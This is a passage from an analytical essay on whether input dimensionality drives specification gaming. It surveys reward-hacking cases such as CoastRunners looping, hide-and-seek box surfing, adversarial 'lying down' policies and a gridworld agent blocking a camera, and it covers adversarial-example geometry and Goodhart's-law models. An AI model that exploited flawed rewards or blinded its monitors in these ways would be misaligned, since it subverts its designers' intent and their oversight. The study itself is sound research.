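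Adding noise removes exploits that depend on perfect repetition but creates exploits that depend on the noise, so it does not simply make a simulator safer. In the Doom experiment, the best setting was a temperature of 1.15, which made the learned predictions slightly more random by widening each possibility by about 7%, whereas Jakobi and colleagues doubled the spread. They had also built their simulator carefully from real measurements, so it probably had fewer errors for extra noise to cover up. They found only inconclusive support for the idea that noise blurs a simulator's other deficiencies.

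They also describe an earlier experiment in which Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera. The controllers did badly on the real robot but succeeded after a few more generations of evolution on it. There too, the main change was to the environment used to test the controllers.

### Changing one number in a reward

Flaws in a score can also change while the dimensions stay the same. Dharna and colleagues quote an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from every saved screen. The agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors, where it stopped at a spot with moving water, flowers and passers-by. The animations kept creating screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn reward more easily by standing there than by walking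 to the next town.

Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This is a single before-and-after account, without the repeated runs of the robot experiment, but the fix changed only one number and added no readings, controls or terms to the reward.

The size of the agent's input still mattered to this exploit. Dharna and colleagues note that an agent that could detect flowers, but not their exact shape and colour, could not have collected reward this way, though it might have found other things that kept changing at the level of detail it could perceive. But a better threshold fixed the problem, so the large input was at most one of several conditions the exploit needed.

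CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is a similar case. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course. Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to maximize the score, and it circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had had no lagoon. This is plausible, because moving a target changes how many points a loop earns without changing the agent or the scoring rule, but nobody has tested it.

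### What happens after a patch

Many other accounts describe researchers who found an exploit, patched it and ran the search again. These accounts are weaker evidence than a planned comparison, since a patch often changes several things at once. The published cases are also a biased sample. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat such surprises as obstacles and fix them without reporting them. Accounts in which the search finds another exploit may be overrepresented, because a patch that works at once is less interesting to report.

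In Baker and colleagues' well-known hide-and-seek experiment from 2020, two teams of simulated agents competed in a MuJoCo playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden, and the seekers for finding them. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first playground had no outer boundary. The hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards with it indefinitely, blocking the seekers' view.

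Baker and colleagues enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes and locked them in place, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But each team also found another exploit. Seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter, and hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

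Surfing worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. A person standing on a box can't move it across a floor by pushing on it, because the push on the box and the push back on the person cancel out. The simulator applied a force to the agent without an opposite force on anything else. If an agent of mass m applies a force F to itself while gripping a box of mass M, the pair accelerates at F/(m + M), less any slowing from friction with the floor. One position and one velocity describe this motion, so the flaw would also exist in a simulation with far fewer dimensions.

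It is unclear which of the two StarCraft exploits came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents first farmed shields and then, after a patch, escaped from the battle. But Jakob Foerster, a researcher they quote, places the escape in the first experiments, which had no extra rewards for intermediate progress. The shield exploit depended on such a reward. The agents therefore seem to have exploited different flaws under different scores, and it would be wrong to conclude that patching one exploit led to the other.

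### Why exploits come back

An optimizer tends to settle on the highest-scoring behaviour it can find, which hides the other exploits. A search can therefore find a new exploit after each of several patches even if the environment contains only a few. Suppose honest play scores 100 and four exploits score 300, 200, 150 and 80. A thorough search finds the 300-point exploit, then the 200-point exploit after a patch, then the 150-point one after another. After the third patch it settles on honest play, and the 80-point exploit never appears. If the patches are clean and the search is strong enough, the number of patches needed to reach honest play is the number of exploits that outscore it, which may be smaller than the total number of flaws in the environment.

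Such sequences can end, as when Sims's creatures swam in ordinary ways once he had fixed his simulator's physics. In hide-and-seek, though, the reward for playing without exploits kept changing. Once the hiders could seal themselves in and lock the ramps, ordinary seeking earned little, which made surfing more attractive. The opponents' progress could therefore expose a flaw that had been there from the start, even though no one had added a dimension to the game.

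A poor patch can also leave most of the original flaw in place. Suppose a search has to arrange two carbon atoms so that their energy is as low as possible. In a simplified model, with distance r measured in units of the proper spacing, the energy is

energy = 1/r¹² − 2/r⁶

The first term represents short-range repulsion, and the second represents attraction. The minimum energy is −1, at r = 1. If the programmer forgets the repulsion term, the model's energy is −2/r⁶, which falls without limit as the atoms get closer, so the search stacks them on a single point.

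The programmer might patch this by forbidding any distance below 0.5. The search then puts the atoms exactly 0.5 apart, where the model gives an energy of −128. With the repulsion included, the energy there would be +3,968. The search exploits the same missing term as before. This problem has only one variable, so repeated exploits don't imply high dimensionality, and may only mean that the patch left the underlying error in place.

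A larger environment could still have more exploits, since each additional kind of object can interact with all the others. The hide-and-seek sequence is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because nobody ran the same agents in an environment with fewer objects and equally faulty physics.

### Exploits without a simulator

A simulator's physics is only approximate, which could explain why gaming occurs there. Evolution in physical hardware removes that approximation. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a board whose switches could connect transistors in many ways. They left out capacitors, which normally set the timing of such a circuit, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded a strong output, a frequency of 25 kilohertz and a steady rhythm.

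As Dharna and colleagues recount, one circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency of its output fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating the signal itself.

The circuit was physical, so its physics could not be inaccurate. One fault was that the score sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A signal picked up from the room scored nearly as well as a real oscillator if it stayed stable for that long. The score also rewarded amplifying noise, because Bird and Layzell had intended amplification as a first step towards a working circuit. The other fault was the assumption that the circuit was isolated from the room. A longer sample might have excluded many of the outside signals, and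 a shielded box would have blocked them, without any change to the number of switches.

The circuit needed only one of the laboratory's variables, the radio signal reaching the board. The rest of the room mattered only as a set of places where such a signal might have existed. One could still argue that this case supports the dimensionality explanation, because a real laboratory has vastly more variables than any simulator. Dharna and colleagues make the related point that exploitable weaknesses are harder to predict in such a rich environment.

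Adrian Thompson's work in the 1990s is a milder case. He evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish between two tones, and it succeeded, partly by using physical effects in the chip that engineers normally design around. It became unreliable when the temperature moved too far from the range in which it had evolved. The score was accurate for the conditions Thompson tested, but it didn't measure performance at other temperatures. Whether this is gaming depends on what he wanted. The circuit succeeded as a demonstration that evolution can use the physics of a chip, but an engineer who needed a dependable product would have had to test candidates at several temperatures, much as Jakobi and colleagues tested theirs with realistic noise.

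Neither circuit could have evolved in an ordinary simulation of ideal electronic parts, which has no stray radio waves and keeps the temperature constant. Simplified physics made the exploits of Sims's creatures and Baker's seekers possible, but it would have prevented the exploits in these circuits.

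## What evidence and arguments support a role for dimensionality?

Most of the exploits so far came from hand-written formulas and physics code. The best evidence that dimensionality plays a role comes from systems that contain a trained neural network, because the number of inputs to the network may affect how easily a search can find the network's mistakes.

### Opponents that win by lying down

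*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied two-player games between simulated robots in MuJoCo. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained policies for such games by having them play each other for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner, which they call the victim, and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The blocker received a reward only at the end of each game, based on whether it had won.

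The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without the two touching. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal one.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical start. The runner then won 99% of games against the new blocker, but lost 78% against the normal one. So the runner had been falling because of how its policy reacted to the blocker's posture. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent wasn't enough to make the runner fall.

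Because the runner never changes, it is effectively part of the new blocker's environment. The result therefore resembles an exploit in a simulator, with a flawed neural network in place of flawed physics. It counts as gaming if the purpose was to train a blocker for use against other runners, but not if the purpose was to find weaknesses in this one.

### Fifteen numbers or twenty-four

Gleave and colleagues hypothesized that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of its readings. They tested this with sumo wrestling, in which a robot wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen. The positions of the opponent's joints supply 24 of the victim's readings when both robots are humanoids, and 15 when both are four-legged "ants". The opponents won much less often as ants than as humanoids.

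This fits the gradient claim, but the two bodies differ in more than the number of joints. A four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple, whatever it observes. The results also varied among humanoids. The humanoid adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. All three victims had the same number of readings, so something else must explain that range.

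A cleaner test would keep the humanoids and hide a few of the 24 readings at a time. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses a similar design for classifiers: it keeps the input size fixed and limits the attack to a smaller set of directions.

### Why mistakes can be close to ordinary inputs

The hypothesis came from research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied them in an artificial problem. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere the point is on.

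In 500 dimensions, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But a gradient-based search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from ordinary points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no mistakes, though this doesn't prove that there were none.

The geometry of spheres explains why a network's mistakes can be rare and still lie close to most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a random point's height along any chosen direction is typically about 1/√n above or below the middle. If the network is wrong about the top 1% of the sphere, its mistakes begin at a height of about 2.33/√n. Most points are near the middle, so they are roughly that far from a mistake. This distance is about 0.49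 for 23 inputs, as in an evaluator that takes HalfCheetah's readings and torques, and 0.02 for the 12,288 inputs of a small colour picture. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the same amount of error gives a greater average distance to the nearest mistake.

Mistakes were avoidable, though, even in high dimensions. A network whose form suited the problem solved the 500-dimensional version perfectly after training on 50 million points. With only a million, it got more than half of its 500 coefficients wrong, but the errors cancelled on nearly every random point.

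Extra inputs can hide flaws through this cancellation. Suppose each of an evaluator's n inputs is +1 or −1, and its weight on each is off by 0.01 in one direction or the other. If the inputs are random, the errors mostly cancel and total about 0.01√n. If the inputs are chosen so that every error has the same sign, the total is 0.01n, √n times as large. That ratio is 4.8 for 23 inputs and 111 for 12,288, so random tests become a worse guide to the worst case as inputs are added. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves a related result for common networks before training. Their sensitivity to a small, well-chosen change in every input grows as the square root of the number of inputs.

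### Does the geometry apply to real pictures?

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that for some problems every classifier has adversarial examples. The proof covers images, but its guarantee is useful only if the images in each class are spread out enough in the space of possible images, and real images may not be.

To test the effect of dimension alone, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many inputs. It also doubles both the distance needed to fool the best possible classifier and the overall size of the picture (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), so relative to that size, fooling the classifier is exactly as hard as before. Networks with ordinary training did become easier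 to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the training. When they trained the networks on adversarial examples, the results matched the theory.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two sets of pictures that each have ten classes and nearly the same number of inputs. The digits at 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 inputs, and the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072. Whichever kind of training was used, classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool. The researchers conclude that complexity matters more than dimensionality. The photographs are more complex, in their view, because neighbouring pixels are less closely related and the pictures in each class vary more.

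*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that when data occupy few dimensions of a large space, many directions lead away from them, so a classifier can be right on the data but wrong very close to them. These results are compatible because a robust classifier may exist even if ordinary training doesn't find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry is "likely not by itself" the explanation for adversarial examples in practice.

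### The same pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They took pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes and shrank each one to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, each on pictures of a single size, and measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

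For the most robust network at each image size, the change needed to fool it was about one-sixth as large at 400 pixels as at 64 for food, and less than one-twentieth as large for the generated scenes. The pictures' subjects stayed the same and the trend held across several kinds of network, so this is good evidence that larger inputs make classifiers easier to fool.

But the trend depends on how one measures the change. For food, the average squared change required fell from 0.000316 to 0.0000568 as the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 480,000. The total squared change, which is the product of the two, rose from 3.9 to 27, so the total distance, its square root, rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The average is a reasonable measure, since the total distance between pictures also grows with their size, but a limit on total distance would give the opposite trend.

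The network's input size can't be the whole explanation either. One of the four network types resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. Without any defence, it still became easier to fool on the larger versions, by a factor of about 6 to 26. Larger versions also contain finer detail, which may itself matter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and the data or in how neural networks are built. An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), found that robustness generally fell as inputs grew, but with most attacks it was also worse for very small inputs.

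### From classifiers to reward models

These experiments tested classifiers, but a learned reward model is also a network that may take thousands of inputs. It too could wrongly score some behaviour that is close to ordinary, and random tests could miss these errors. If so, a search that improves a policy in small steps could reach them quickly.

A policy search can exploit only mistakes that make the score too high, but this restriction may not make them much harder to find. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that if the desired label covers at least a fixed share of the input space, forcing a classifier to give that label takes only a fixed extra distance. For a share of one in a thousand, the extra distance is √(ln 1,000/π), or about 1.5. That holds for both 12,288 and 480,000 inputs, although the diagonal of the space grows from 111 to 693. In their experiments, the extra change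 needed became smaller as the pictures got larger. However, a region of absurdly high scores might cover far less than a thousandth of the space, and its share might shrink as the number of inputs grows, in which case the theorem would not apply.

Someone attacking a classifier can alter every pixel, but a policy can only produce images that the robot's body allows. An image of HalfCheetah contains 12,288 numbers, but with a fixed camera and background, nine positions and angles determine all of them. The relevant count may therefore be the number of directions the policy controls, as in Gleave and colleagues' hypothesis, rather than the number of inputs the evaluator has.

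The other difference is that an attacker usually has to stay close to the original picture, whereas a policy search can move far from its starting point and eventually exploit mistakes there. The geometry mainly affects how soon the search reaches a mistake, so it is one part of exploitability.

### When does a wrong proxy do harm?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a proxy that already contains an error and ask whether optimizing it harder does harm. Their model is

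proxy = goal + error

for a large set of random candidates. They select the candidates with the highest proxy scores and calculate what happens to the goal as the selection gets stricter. In most of the paper, they assume that the error is independent of the goal.

The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. It falls extremely fast under a normal distribution, but under a power law, making an error ten times as large reduces its probability only by some fixed factor, such as a thousand.

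| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | keeps rising, but is less and less related to the proxy |
| Bounded | Exponential | rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | keeps rising, and the proxy remains a very good guide |
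| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | eventually falls |

Suppose a candidate's proxy score is its goal score plus an error, and it needs a proxy score of at least 10 to be selected. A candidate with a goal score of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and one with a goal score of 0 needs an error of at least 10. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than one above 9, so almost every selected candidate has a goal score of 1. If the chance of exceeding a given size instead falls with the cube of that size, the larger error is only 27% rarer. At a threshold of 100, it is only 3% rarer. With errors like these, raising the threshold makes selection depend mainly on error, and the average goal score of the selected candidates approaches that of the whole population.

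The damage can be worse if errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse outcomes have thicker-tailed errors, and the goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect if both have light tails, but they give an example of over-optimization with a heavy-tailed error.

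None of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems refers to the number of dimensions, and their simulation has a single adjustable number. A program makes 100 recommendations to a user, each a point on a line. The user starts out preferring items near 0.2, but this preference drifts towards whatever the program recommends. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower one, and the adjustable number sets how far the program moves in response. The goal is the user's total satisfaction. The proxy is the same formula, except that it underestimates how fast the user's preference drifts.

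El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 random settings. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a goal score of 986, while the highest goal score was 56,539. They call this suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems. The satisfaction formula probably explains much of the drop, because a small error about the user can change the score enormously. A recommendation that matches the user's current preference exactly is worth 100,000 points, but one that misses by 0.1 is worth about 100. Even so, strong optimization defeated the proxy's purpose in a one-dimensional search.

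### Does dimensionality change the tail?

Dimensionality could still matter if it made the tail thicker, which depends on how the errors combine. If the total error is a sum of many independent errors with light tails, adding more of them brings its distribution closer to normal, one of the milder cases in the table. If the errors follow a power law, the tail of their sum follows a power law with the same exponent. In that case, extra dimensions change the size of the total error but not how quickly its tail falls.

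If errors multiply, extra dimensions thicken the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a score is the product of several estimates, each typically off by about 20%. An error three standard deviations above the norm would multiply the score by about 2.3 with two estimates and by about 400 with 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have no theorem for errors distributed this way. In their numerical calculations, which they treat with caution, the goal's value rose, fell and then rose again.

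But a simulator can also produce a heavy tail with only two variables. With Euler's method, the energy of a weight on a spring grows by a factor of about e^(ω²ht), where ω is the speed of the oscillation, h is the time step and t is the length of the test. Suppose a search draws ω at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 radians per second. The chance that energy grows by more than a factor of y then falls roughly as

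y^(−1/(8ht))

which is a power law. In a 10-second test with a step of 0.01 seconds, the exponent is −1.25, and about 1 candidate in 31,000 gains more than a thousand times its starting energy. That is about one in the longest of Sims's runs. With a step of 0.001 seconds the exponent is −12.5, and such a gain would practically never happen. The time step changes the tail of the error while the number of variables stays at two.

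### More variables, more combinations

Dimensionality could also increase gaming by giving a search more exploits to find. Suppose an exploit requires particular values of k variables. A system with d variables has "d choose k" sets of k variables, a number that grows roughly as d^k when d is much larger than k.

Let k be 4, and suppose that one set in a million contains a flaw. As in the earlier example of an exploit that depends on four numbers, a random candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering any given flaw, whatever d is. The table shows the candidate's chance of triggering at least one flaw. In the last column, each of the other d − 4 variables also has an independent 1% chance of spoiling any given exploit.

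| Variables (d) | Sets of 4 | Expected flaws | Chance of triggering at least one | Chance if other variables can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 0.0002 | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 51 million |
| 100 | 3.9 million | 3.9 | 0.04% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 41 billion | about 41,000 | 98% | 0.019% |

This is probably the best theoretical case for the gradient claim, because gaming becomes much more likely even though no single exploit gets easier to hit. It assumes that the share of sets with a flaw stays constant. If the simulator instead had a fixed number of flaws, extra variables wouldn't add any. It also assumes that the additional variables don't interfere. With a small chance of interference, nearly all the growth between 100 and 1,000 variables disappears.

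Some of these combinations may also trigger the same bug. Sims's jumping creatures launched themselves by knocking two body parts together. A creature with 4 parts has 6 pairs that might collide, and one with 10 parts has 45. The larger creature has more ways to trigger the bug, but a single patch to the collision code fixes it for every pair.

*MONA* (2025) used a small gridworld where an agent could hack its reward by blocking a camera with boxes, and varied how many boxes this took. Its training method limits how many steps ahead the agent optimizes. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimize further ahead without learning the exploit. Enlarging the grid was less informative, because it lengthened both the exploit and the intended behaviour. This is some evidence that exploits with more parts are harder to reach, but the experiment did not test whether more variables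 produce more exploits.

### Were the simple systems really simple?

A defender of the dimensionality explanation can accept that specification gaming occurs in simple simulations and reply that the designers' objectives were complicated. Natural walking involves posture, smoothness, balance and the use of the feet, and a reward with two terms leaves most of that out. A simulated walker that learns to slide may therefore have few joints even though the designer's objective has many dimensions.

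This reply is fair for gaits, but it works less well where the designers wanted one thing, such as laps of a track in Boat Race or a high jump in Krčah's experiments. One could add "without somersaulting" to the description of a high jump, but only after seeing the exploit. To test the reply, designers could list the attributes they want before training, then compare rewards that each omit one attribute from a short or long list.

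Another reply is that a simulator with few variables on paper may contain many more. The Atari console that ran Q*bert had 128 bytes of memory, or 1,024 bits, and nobody knows how many of them the blinking-cube bug involved. The state of a physics engine also includes contacts and rounding errors that never appear in a robot's sensor readings. The radio circuit is an even better example, because the exploit came from a part of the laboratory that the experimenters hadn't considered part of the system.

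Some examples are small enough to rule out hidden variables, though. The means-as-ends problem has three states, the spring has one position and one velocity, and both calculations include everything in the system. If a defender of the threshold claim also counted the memory of the computer running the calculation, no simulated system would be low-dimensional, and the claim wouldn't apply to anything in a simulator.

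The best-supported reply is that small systems are easier to repair. Sims got his swimmers to paddle just by using a more accurate method of calculating motion. Gleave and colleagues had less success retraining their runner against the blocker that lay down. That blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one originally had. The new blocker had to trip the runner physically, though, which Gleave and colleagues take as a sign that repeated retraining might help.

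Shafahi and colleagues describe a similar pattern among image classifiers. Attackers quickly broke many proposed defences, while robust classifiers for handwritten digits were easier to train. But the digit images are simpler as well as smaller, and the comparison with photographs of nearly equal size suggested that simplicity mattered more than size.

The number of combinations gives this reply some theoretical support. Nobody will patch thousands of unrelated flaws in a large system one at a time, though a single change may remove them all if they share a cause, such as a coarse time step. Flaws that are hard to repair are a reason to worry more about large systems, but they don't show that the systems' size caused the gaming.

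### What collected stories can and can't measure

Much of the evidence about simple systems comes from anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues and by Dharna and colleagues. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, of which 16 are newly documented first-hand accounts and the rest come from public descriptions. They left out most tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they included successes such as AlphaGo's Move 37 as well as failures.

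How the editors selected their stories matters little for the threshold claim, because a single counterexample refutes it. The story only has to be true, and the system has to have had few dimensions by the relevant count.

The gradient claim is about rates, so testing it requires the total number of runs as well as the number that involved gaming. Lehman and colleagues published 32 of the 90 stories they received, but we can't infer from this what share of runs involved gaming. Dharna and colleagues say their collection demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". That may well be true, but 26 selected stories can't establish it without some idea of how many projects had nothing to report.

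Suppose researchers carry out 1,000 projects with small systems and 1,000 with large ones, and gaming occurs in 50 of the small ones and 200 of the large ones. A robot that slides on its face is easy to spot and fun to describe, so suppose researchers report 40% of the small-system cases. Gaming in a large system may go unnoticed, so suppose they report only 10% of those cases. A collection would then contain 20 stories of each kind, although the true rates differ by a factor of four. Different reporting habits could just as easily create a difference where none exists, so neither the abundance of stories about simple robots nor the growing number about language models is evidence for or against the gradient claim.
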